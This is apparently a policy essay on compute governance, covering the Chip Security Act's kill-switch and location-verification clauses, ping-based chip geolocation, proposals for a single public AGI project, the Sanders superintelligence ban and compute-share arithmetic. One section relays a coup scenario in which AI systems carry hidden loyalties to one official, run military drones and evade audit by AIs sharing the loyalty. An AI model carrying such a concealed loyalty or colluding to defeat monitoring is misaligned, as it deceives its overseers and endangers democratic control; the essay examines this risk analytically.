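Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025. A near-identical House bill, reproduced in the text archive AGORA as *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), followed a week later. Both would have required every advanced AI chip to carry location verification before export, starting 180 days after the law took effect. The Commerce Department would then have studied stronger measures, including "workload verification methods" and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, and would have had to require any that the secretary of commerce judged appropriate. The permitted aims included any national security or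 foreign policy objective the secretary considered appropriate. Neither bill had a clause on kill switches, which shut chips down remotely.

These drafts covered only chips going to or moving within foreign countries. Even so, they would have let the secretary go all the way from a registry to remote enforcement without returning to Congress.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, said he wanted confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military". A week before the vote, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*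 (2026). The bill met little opposition in committee, though accounts of the vote differ. The Bloomberg Government report describes a voice vote, while Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the result as 42 to 0.

The committee replaced compulsory location verification with a choice of methods, which the department would make:

- Inspectors visit the buyer's site periodically and count the chips.
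- A company attests, also periodically, that it can account for all of its chips.
- The chip answers pings from a trusted server.
- The department accepts some other mechanism that shows with enough confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The deadline for having a method in place moved from 180 days to a year. Rehman points out that the department would also be allowed, but no longer obliged, to require stronger mechanisms that it found appropriate.

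In June, Representative Bill Huizenga, the House sponsor, offered the scheme as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment softens the scheme further in places. The committee wanted chips secured "to the maximum extent practicable", but the amendment requires this only as far as it matches recommendations that the department itself would send to Congress within 210 days. The final rule would also no longer have to make companies report chips whose location they can't confirm, though it "may include" that duty.

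On workload monitoring, the June amendment is silent. The 2025 order to study it has gone, and so has the order to study changing a chip's functions, though the department could still examine "any other method" it considered appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. The kill-switch provision is a rule of construction, meaning an instruction to judges about how to read the rest. Nothing in the scheme may be construed "to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a set area.)

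The amendment's wording is weaker than a ban, since a law that doesn't direct an official to do something may still allow it. Supporters nevertheless describe it as a ban. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. A secretary who wanted a kill switch would cite the open-ended power to require "enhanced" mechanisms. The secretary's opponents would answer that such mechanisms exist to show where a chip is, which a kill switch does not do. They are probably right, but Congress could remove the doubt by writing "the Secretary may not".

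The same list provides that nothing directs the secretary to apply the rules to chips in the United States. The loose wording matters less here because the powers cover only exported chips, so the scheme gives the department no authority to demand the location of a chip in Ohio.

The amendment meets the guardrails on size and purpose well. It covers only products designed or marketed for data centres, and its main aim is to catch smuggling, which is already a crime. It also requires the department to prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when developing stronger mechanisms.

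The amendment does worse at limiting discretion. The secretary could require different methods "by geographical region and by party", in light of foreign policy objectives, so one cloud company might sign a form twice a year while its competitor received inspectors. If the competitor's owner also had a newspaper that criticised the president, the company would struggle to prove that the criticism was the reason for the inspections. The amendment also adopts the administrative provisions of existing export law, which exempt many of the department's decisions from ordinary court review and keep much of its information from the public. The government would learn more, but the public would see little beyond the reports the department sends to Congress.

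The scheme would at least be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would require about ten extra staff, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Ten people cannot visit many data centres, so they would have to depend on companies' own statements and automatic location checks.

### Finding a chip by timing a signal

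Ping-based verification works because no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a key that only it holds and sends the result back, and the server times the round trip. The signature shows which chip replied, and the time sets a limit on how far the chip can be from the server.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply three milliseconds later. The signal spent at most 1.5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 300 kilometres by fibre. It can't be in Shanghai, which is some 3,800 kilometres away, because a round trip there would take at least 38 milliseconds. One reading doesn't give the chip's exact location, but readings from several servers narrow the area, since the chip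 must be within range of all of them.

Congested networks and slow equipment add delay, which can make a chip seem further away than it is but never closer. A smuggler who relayed the signal from Singapore to a chip in Shanghai would add delay that exposes the chip's distance. To cheat, the smuggler would have to copy the secret key out of the chip and answer from a decoy near the server, so the test is only as reliable as the chip's protection of its key. An honest owner with a poor connection might also fail the test and have to prove their innocence some other way.

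Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that ping-based location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but far too coarse to distinguish a newspaper's basement from the bank next door. A government that wanted to know which building held a chip would need an inspector or an address in a register. A ping also can't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company renting time on a properly located cluster in Malaysia would pass every location check, so the department wrote a separate licensing rule for remote access.

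### Objections and replies

The chip industry's main objection was that tracking might be infeasible. Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia had given private assurance that it was feasible, but he conceded that its staff never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America. Nvidia's own actions have since settled much of the question. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are. The software is free, and Nvidia presents it as a way to fight "possible smuggling and diversion" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

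The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and checks them using server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), so it's hard to call tracking infeasible. But Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement, and checking cooperative customers is easier than catching a smuggler trying to deceive the software. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* treats cost-effectiveness and value to enforcers as separate questions from whether the method works.

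Security specialists had a different worry, that a mechanism letting an authority query or change a chip from outside gives attackers a new target. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes this case against the 2025 texts and objects in particular to mechanisms that would check a chip's workload or degrade its performance. The objection was strong against those texts, and it overlaps with Ball's warning about backdoors. Much of it no longer applies now that the order to study such mechanisms has been dropped. The ping itself still adds a real risk, because it needs a protected key and software that answers outside requests, but that risk is far smaller than the risk from a switch that turns the chip off.

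Other critics think the scheme is too weak. Rehman notes that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could move chips back before the inspectors came. Nuclear inspectors deal with this problem by arriving unannounced. The Super Micro case is also a reason to doubt company attestations. If the charges are true, a co-founder of a large American supplier was diverting the chips, and a form signed by his company would have given little assurance.

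These complaints matter for entrenchment because they come from people who want the law to succeed. Rehman would make the optional record of each chip's location and user compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future international treaty. That may well be a good idea, but it is also how a narrow law gets wider, as well-meaning people find gaps and ask the legislature to fill them.

The act's prospects improved sharply in early December. Lawmakers had moved in July to put three chip measures into the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee,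 backed the chip measures for the first time. Politico called this "a significant endorsement" in a report quoted by Political Wire (2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his approval was the last the measures needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will very probably become law. But the negotiators had not released their text by 4 December, and the clauses that matter most here, on kill switches and chips inside the United States, could still change.

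One of the companion measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress 30 days to block licences for certain advanced chip sales. With a check like this, lawmakers can tighten control over chips without handing all of it to the president.

### Can a registry stay a registry?

A path from tracking to control has four steps, and they meet quite different obstacles.

1. *Tracking exported chips.* A rule would probably be enough for much of this. Advanced chips already need an export licence, and the Congressional Budget Office notes that applicants have no presumption of approval, so the department has plenty of room to attach conditions. The Chip Security Act would turn an option into a duty and extend demands for information to companies that hold no licence. Inspections and attestations need no change to the chips, and pings need only software or firmware, the built-in code that runs a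 device.
2. *Tracking domestic chips.* This needs no new hardware, but the department would need a new statute or an adventurous reading of an old one. President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act to demand reports on large clusters, so a president might try to do without Congress.
3. *Licensing.* For chips abroad, a rule has already done it: the department announced its remote-access licence on 16 November and put it into effect three days later. A general licence to buy or run chips at home would need a new law. It would need no new hardware, because officials can fine an unlicensed owner or send the police.
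4. *Remote enforcement.* A dependable version needs different hardware, such as chips built to check for an expiring certificate. For chips at home it would need a new law as well. For exported chips, a determined secretary could try the disputed power to require "enhanced" mechanisms.

A government need not take these steps in order. The United States licensed exports long before it tried to track them, and the November licence came before the registry statute. But each step makes the next one easier. A licence is easy to enforce when officials already have a list of every holder, and the Congressional Budget Office expects the committee's version of the act to increase the number of export licences that the department refuses. In that estimate, more information leads to more refusals. The law intends this effect as a way to curb smuggling, but the same effect on domestic chips would worry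 anyone who distrusted the officials.

Compute powers do not always grow, however, and those in this bill shrank. Between May 2025 and June 2026, the bill lost the study of workload checks, the study of ways to alter chips and the duty to impose whatever the secretary found appropriate, and it gained a clause about kill switches. Critics usually blame industry pressure for weak laws, but here it seems to have made the bill safer. It worked because the affected companies were rich, organised and able to lobby a receptive Congress, advantages that a dissident newspaper may lack.

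The obstacles also differ in how quickly a captured legislature could remove them. The step to domestic tracking depends on a vote, which a leader who controlled both chambers could win in a week. The hardware obstacle would last longer. If the chips in a country's data centres were built without a component for remote control, a new law cannot add one. The government would have to order a new design, wait for factories to produce it, and then wait for owners to replace their existing chips, which would probably take years and be hard to hide.

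A government could shorten that wait by ordering the few large cloud companies to cut off a customer, which works on any chip. It could also press Nvidia to send out firmware that disables chips whose owners lack permission. Owners could refuse the update or disconnect their machines, unless a law or sales contract required them to keep the manufacturer's software running and online. Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds is roughly this kind of contract. It applies only abroad and is used only to check locations, but a clause that makes owners stay connected deserves more suspicion than a list of serial numbers.

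For the same reason, narrow oversight is safest when it uses the least capable tool that will do the job. Site visits and sworn counts are slow and easy to fool, but an incumbent cannot use them to disable chips. Pings are faster and also leave the chip running. If Congress later wants to track large clusters at home, it could require their owners to file reports and still ban any mechanism that disables a chip. A future leader could repeal the ban, but would then have to start building such a mechanism.

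## The case for a single public AI project with shared control

Under narrow oversight, a government would know who trains frontier models and on how many chips, but companies would still race one another, and each would guard its models only as well as it could afford to. Some people think the dangers of advanced AI call for a centralised project, in which one organisation under public authority does all frontier development in a country or alliance and the law bars everyone else. This is the strongest form of state allocation, because a rival developer could not buy access to frontier training at any price.

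Companies that fear being overtaken may cut corners on safety, whereas a single public project would have no domestic rival. A single project would also give thieves fewer targets. They mostly want a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Citizens can also vote out a government, but not a chief executive. Senator Sanders raised this concern about accountability in September 2026, when he objected to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" in his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. However, he wants to ban superintelligence rather than have the government build it.

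By April 2025, a U.S. congressional commission had called for a Manhattan Project for AI, as Forethought noted in its report on coups. A 2025 bill in Congress would direct officials to draw up options for managing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, "including potential nationalization".

### What members would pool, and who would direct it

In a national version, the leading companies' chips, researchers and model weights would go to an agency or a contractor, and whoever ran it would probably answer to the president. The most detailed design, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, is international and includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organisation that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful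 work more cheaply than people, including experts.

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would pool money and, more importantly, the right to train frontier models. No member could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved the run and checked that the result could not do much to automate AI research. The newspaper group's 2,000 H100s would take about 40 years to reach that threshold. Members could still buy advanced chips for smaller jobs. Private companies would build the AI under contract, with half the project's compute in the United States and half in other founding countries.

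Votes would follow ownership. The United States would hold 52 per cent, the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, and non-members that kept to the rules 10 per cent. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US government could make them alone. Major decisions, such as choosing the contractor, deploying a model, releasing its weights or amending the treaty, would need two-thirds. The United States could block any of these but would need allies to pass one. The nine founders together would hold 67 per cent, just enough to do so.

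However, the draft treaty could let the United States pass major decisions alone. Companies could buy shares but not votes. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only voting shares, the American share would rise to 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, which would be enough. The proposal's summary prevents this by also requiring agreement from two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty omits that condition. The author expects to be wrong on many specifics, and this omission is easy to fix.

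A harder problem is that the list of major decisions omits two matters, which leaves them to a simple majority. One is who may use a model inside the project before deployment, which is where exclusive access would begin. The other is changes to the training threshold, which the draft leaves to the project. An American president who controlled his country's votes could therefore decide both, unless the treaty said otherwise. The draft does give the allies a say over the AI's own rules, which are supposed to keep it from being loyal to any single country or person.

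The design also has physical safeguards. Every founding government would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres and would hold part of the encrypted weights. The author suggests a method such as Shamir's Secret Sharing, in which holders can rebuild a secret only if enough of them combine their parts. But the author doubts that the United States would accept the kill switches, and offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. The allies could then shrink the project but could not stop a president from using the American chips.

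### One Western project or several

The first question is whether to have a single project at all. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares one project with several and finds the usual reasons for centralising less certain than they look.

Hadshar and Davidson agree that a single project would probably reduce the race between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow down separate companies too. Competition also does some good, because rivals scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products where customers can tell the difference.

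Centralising could ease or intensify the race with China. If pooling all the West's compute made the American project faster, the project might gain a large enough lead to pause when its systems became dangerous. But China might centralise as well, or try to slow the project by blockading Taiwan. A large government project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies. And a government that had justified centralising as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

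A single project would have fewer security systems to defend against theft and could draw on the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew very large, it would have more people and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. The note concludes that centralising is more likely to stop less capable thieves from stealing model weights than to stop China, which has the skill and would have an even stronger motive. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies.

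Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a single project would concentrate power, although they can't say by how much. It would remove the competitors who have both the skill and the motive to expose its misconduct. It could also keep its best models to itself, whereas competing companies have to sell good models or lose customers. The project would work more closely with the government than any one of several companies would, partly because the president would not have to divide his or her time among them. Its designers could add competition and checks on its officials, but these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse.

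Their overall view is that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. Their best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that it would do more harm than good because of the concentration of power. Several things could overturn that guess:

- Only a single project turns out to be securable against theft.
- Regulation fails to restrain racing between Western companies.
- China lacks the chips to respond, so that centralising really does lengthen the American lead.
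- Someone designs a single project that reliably shares access and resists a coup.
- Other dangers are so much larger that they outweigh the political one. (The authors put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, and know that many people put it higher.)

They also reject the claim that centralisation is inevitable. Rising costs would reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, the market could support at least two. Governments could protect national security through contracts and partnerships, as they do with defence companies.

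These arguments rest on judgement rather than measurement. They are most persuasive on the political danger, because a single project removes outside rivals by definition, while the gains in safety and security depend on how China, thieves and officials react. The note also argues that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is probably larger than the difference between one project and several.

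### If the first project became a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a scenario in which one AI project gets so far ahead that the others no longer matter. The project's board decides whose wishes its AGI will follow. The AGI then speeds up AI research so much that it soon produces superintelligence, a process known as an intelligence explosion. The project might use the superintelligence to disarm other states and prevent anyone else from catching up. Its board would then in effect be an unelected world government.

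If that might happen, the note says, four features become more desirable:

- *Government-led.* Nobody designed company boards to hold political power, and a chief executive might outwit or ignore one. A government would probably take over a private project anyway, in a hurry and without its allies.
- *Multilateral.* If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.
- *Run by democracies.* In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries likeliest to join the project, the figure was 31 per cent.
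- *Time-limited.* Members would replace the first arrangement once they had had time to think and AI to help them. The draft treaty allows five years after AGI, or until 2045 if that comes sooner.

However, the coalition would be harder for outsiders to restrain. According to the same note, other countries would probably have some leverage over a single government's project, because they could threaten war or withhold parts of the chip supply chain. A coalition that included the whole supply chain would be much less vulnerable to such threats.

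The two notes answer different questions, so neither refutes the other. Hadshar and Davidson compare one Western project with several across all the considerations they can think of. The 2026 note is about who should own a single project, given that one might end up in charge, and it explicitly makes no claim that its preferred features are best overall. Someone could prefer several companies today and still want allied governments to share control if one project began to pull ahead of the others.

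The two sources suggest different levels of risk that one AI developer will pull far ahead of the rest. Hadshar and Davidson think governments could keep that risk very low. For example, regulators could make the leading developer sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute. The later note says the evidence can't rule out a very fast and concentrated intelligence explosion.

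Forethought's Intelsat design is harder to reconcile with the 2024 note. It would give the project at least a temporary monopoly on developing AGI, and its author tentatively ranked it above regulated private companies. The author has since grown more hesitant, partly because they now think a sudden intelligence explosion driven by better software would be less dramatic, and partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI do what its developers intend.

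Newer evidence bears on the first doubt. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in a period ending in October 2025, and that AI's help with research explained most of the speed-up, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). This doubling in the pace of improvement falls far short of the explosion in the scenario, but it suggests that a plan for a runaway leader is worth making in advance.

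### How a single project could enable a coup

Forethought's 2025 coup report adds the danger of secret loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else. In one invented scenario, the head of a US government project replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He has them build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system, including those that run the army's drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, robots surround the White House. An official takes power in this scenario, but a president who controlled the project could use the same method.

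Forethought gives three reasons why a single project is riskier than several. One is that nobody outside the project could find hidden loyalties in its AI systems. The project would know far more than any outside auditor about how to create and detect them, and the AI systems auditing it from within might share the loyalty they were looking for. If several projects had similar abilities, their systems could monitor one another.

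A single project is also more likely to lead to exclusive access, because fewer independent developers would have strong models and no competition would push the project to share its own. It would be a single point of failure too, since if the government and the army got all their AI from one supplier, a hidden loyalty or a software flaw could be present in every system they used.

The report advises governments to avoid centralising unless other risks make it necessary, and in that case to insist on these conditions:

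- The project centralises as little as possible. It works in partnership with private companies instead of nationalising them, and several organisations sell access to its models.
- Several public bodies oversee it, including legislative committees and courts, and ideally allied governments.
- Formal rules require its AI to follow the law, forbid its use for personal or party gain, and oblige the project to share frontier capabilities with several parties.
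- Senior officials inside the project can check one another, so that nobody has too much power to act alone.

These conditions would do a lot to stop an opportunist, but some would be much weaker than others against a president set on entrenchment. He could replace the senior officials and ignore the rules on political use. If his party controlled the legislature, its committees might not object. He would have more trouble with companies that already had copies of the project's models and with allied governments that held part of the weights, because they would have something he needed or could not easily take away. Hadshar and Davidson asked what would make a powerful project obey its checks, and had seen no plan with a good enough answer. Conditions that leave equipment or models with other parties come closest to providing one.

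### Confining the project to pre-training

Hadshar and Davidson end their note by suggesting that a public project do only pre-training and safety testing. It would then share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive part of training, in which a language model learns general patterns. Post-training then adapts it for particular uses.

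A more detailed version appeared in the online discussion of the note. The project would pre-train models, assess them for catastrophic risks and do whatever post-training those jobs required. The law would forbid it to do anything else. More than five companies would fine-tune the models and sell products built on them, each testing its own uses for safety. Only the project could increase the compute used for pre-training, so companies could not race one another at that stage. Because the project could not sell services or lobby, it could not charge monopoly prices or spend profits on politics.

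This would protect a newspaper quite well in ordinary times. If one company refused its business under political pressure, the newspaper could go to another. A ban on selling AI also requires far less judgement to apply than a ban on misusing it, so breaches would be easier to prove.

It does less to limit what happens inside the project. The permitted work includes creating AI systems that do AI research, which are among the most useful systems for extending a lead or hiding a loyalty in a model. The project would also have each new model before any company did. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computing than pre-training, so a president's allies inside the project could adapt a model for political work without using enough compute to attract attention. If someone had hidden a loyalty in the original model, every company's version might inherit it.

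The companies could also still compete in post-training, where developers have found large gains since 2024. According to the discussion itself, someone still had to work out whether the limits on the project would hold. Independent inspectors with access to its computing logs would be a sensible minimum.

### A department that forbids instead of building

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would centralise authority over frontier AI in a department that, as its sponsors describe it, would regulate the technology but not build it. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on "advanced" systems, which its official summary defines as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would begin at once and last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear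 rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Cappelletti reported that several employees of leading labs endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

As its sponsors present it, the department's authority over compute would be mostly indirect. The duties Sanders and Casar list concern AI systems. The department would monitor them at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Sanders and Casar also mention export controls, but as a foreign policy tool. Still, the department couldn't enforce a threshold measured in operations without knowing who has large clusters and how long they run, and its access to AI labs' data centres would help it find out.

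The threshold is also low, at a hundredth of the level in the Intelsat treaty. The 2,000 H100s in the earlier example could reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in under five months. A university that trained a medical model on them for that long would need a charter, even if the department had never rationed chips.

Sanders has also targeted compute more directly, with a March 2026 bill that would stop the construction of new data centres until lawmakers passed protections against AI's dangers (U.S. Congress, 2026). This would need no chip licences, but it would favour whoever already had data centres.

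The superintelligence ban could reach much further than the threshold suggests. Reason, a libertarian magazine hostile to the bill, quotes a clause against any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six listed traits, the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate such research. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the frontier labs' current AI, which is a fair reading of the quoted wording. In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that builds better AI, which he thought some Republicans might support.

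The end of the pause matters as much for entrenchment as its start. The president can normally fire the head of a cabinet department, and a president who wanted to prolong the pause might leave posts empty or delay the rules. Later, the president could press the department to charter a friendly company first. A fixed end date that only Congress could extend would remove the temptation to stall, and published tests for a charter would weaken the temptation to favor a company.

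A ban that bound everyone would also prevent anyone from having exclusive access to the most dangerous systems, which no single project can guarantee. The sponsors' definition of superintelligence covers AI capable of disempowering humanity by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". But American courts usually presume that the word "person" in a statute excludes the government unless the statute indicates otherwise. If the ban didn't clearly cover federal agencies, it could leave only the president free to build superintelligence.

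## How much political advantage a larger share of compute gives

People who fear a government monopoly on AI assume, perhaps wrongly, that whoever has most of the chips will have the best AI and that the best AI will win political fights. A company with an enormous number of chips can still build a mediocre model, and a government can lose an election despite having an excellent one.

Chips also do two different jobs, training models and running copies of them. A lead in training might give a president a better legal strategist than anyone else's. A lead in running would let the tax authority assign a million competent auditors to opposition donors. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and training on one side and running its products on the other, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks what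 goes into AI progress.)

Laws that set a threshold based on the number of operations used to train a model do not restrict running a trained model. A newspaper group with 2,000 H100s may never need to train a model if someone else publishes one good enough to search the documents leaked to it.

### An invented example

Suppose the executive directs 60 per cent of the available compute and its critics have 5 per cent between them. The executive's model is also four times as efficient, meaning that it does four times as much useful work with the same compute. A crude measure of relative advantage multiplies the two ratios:

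relative advantage = (60 ÷ 5) × (4 ÷ 1) = 12 × 4 = 48

Now suppose the law caps the executive's share at 20 per cent and both sides can use the same models. The advantage falls to (20 ÷ 5) × 1 = 4.

All these numbers are made up. Both results are probably too high, because 48 times as much work rarely has 48 times the political effect. The tenth lawyer on a case, for example, adds less than the second. Taking square roots is a simple way to allow for these diminishing returns, and it reduces 48 to about 7 and 4 to 2.

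| Case | Ratio of shares | Ratio of efficiency | Advantage | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent share, better model | 12 | 4 | 48 | 6.9 |
| 20 per cent cap, better model | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 60 per cent share, same models | 12 | 1 | 12 | 3.5 |
| 20 per cent cap, same models | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

With these numbers, giving critics the same models helps them slightly more than capping the executive's chips does. Neutral parties, which hold the remaining 35 per cent in the first case, could also help the critics. If one of them, a cloud company with 20 per cent of the compute, rented all of it to the critics, the executive's advantage would drop from 48 to just under 10.

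The formula leaves out most of politics. An incumbent with an advantage of 48 still loses an election if enough people vote for someone else and officials count the votes honestly. Soldiers can refuse orders, at least until AI can replace those who do. Judges can block a decree without any compute. A newspaper that readers trust may do more damage with one document than a distrusted government can repair with a million well-written messages. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage as a separate challenge for a US national project, in addition to getting the lead.

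It also describes a single moment. RAND has modelled two rival economies in which better technology leads to wider use, and wider use improves the technology further. If something similar happened between a government and its critics, a modest advantage could grow into a large one.

### Who has the chips

No government is close to owning 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI found that companies' share of capacity rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, which left about a fifth for all public bodies combined. Governments are trying to catch up. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counted more new government-backed infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024, but it would take a great many of them to change the split between companies and governments.

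An executive who wanted 60 per cent would therefore have to control chips owned by others, mostly by a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters were on American soil in May 2025. A US president who could command those five companies, or every cluster on US territory, would have more than the 60 per cent in the example. The leader of a smaller country could seize every chip at home and still have less compute than critics could rent abroad, unless the government also cut off foreign cloud services.

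A company can own a large share of the world's AI chips without having the best model. Meta owned about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, and in May 2026 it was still spending heavily to catch up. Google owned about a quarter but seemed to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic at agentic coding, in which a model writes software with little supervision. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports these figures and estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest went to other work, such as choosing which advertisements people see. A president who took over all of this compute would also need the researchers, data and methods to train good models with it.

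The gap between ownership and use may close. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of operating compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20 per cent and grew a third faster each year than the whole industry, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. Epoch AI calls this a naïve illustration, but if that happened, a president would have two companies to pressure instead of a whole industry.

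The critics' 5 per cent is also far more than any newspaper or opposition party has. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably running worldwide at the end of 2025, so 5 per cent would be 800,000, more than Epoch AI thinks Elon Musk's xAI had. The newspaper's 2,000 chips are one part in 8,000 of the world total, which would give the executive in the example an advantage of about 19,000. But the newspaper needs only enough AI to read its documents and protect its sources, and a ratio can't show whether it has enough.

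### How far behind the critics would be

Critics don't need a frontier developer's permission to use an open-weight model, because anyone can download its published weights. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on an index that combines many tests. That gap was about the same as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

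The lag is longer in some of the areas that matter most here. By October the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had put the cyber gap at four to seven months. Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open models, because developers can train towards questions they have already seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those with secret questions.

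The advantage a model gains from each month's lead depends on how fast AI is improving. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, defined as the time skilled people take to do them. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on its data, puts the recent doubling time at about three and a half months, down from seven. At the faster rate, a model four months ahead can handle tasks about 2.2 times as long, a model seven months ahead can handle tasks four times as long, and a model ten months ahead can handle tasks about seven times as long. If task length is a fair stand-in for efficiency, a seven-month lead would roughly match the invented efficiency ratio of four.

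It is only a rough stand-in. If the critics' model can't do a task at all, running more copies may not help. These lags also compare open models with closed models that outsiders can test, so a government that kept its best model secret for six months would add six months to its lead.

But cyber capabilities spread quickly. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Such attacks don't require 60 per cent of the world's compute, which weakens the idea that one leader could monopolise hacking. But it also means that a newspaper now has to defend itself against many more attackers.

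Someone still has to own or rent the chips that run these models. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (Tunguz, 2026). At one byte per parameter, its weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s. That is far too much for a reporter's laptop, but the newspaper's cluster could hold more than fifty copies of the model, each serving many reporters at once.

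### Doing more with less compute

Followers also benefit because the training compute needed for a given capability falls steadily. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold fall each year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate, based only on the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far.

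If the newspaper started its four-year run of 10²⁶ operations a year later and aimed for the same capability, Epoch AI's best guess is that the run would take under five months. It would take two years at the slow end of the interval and about a month at the fast end.

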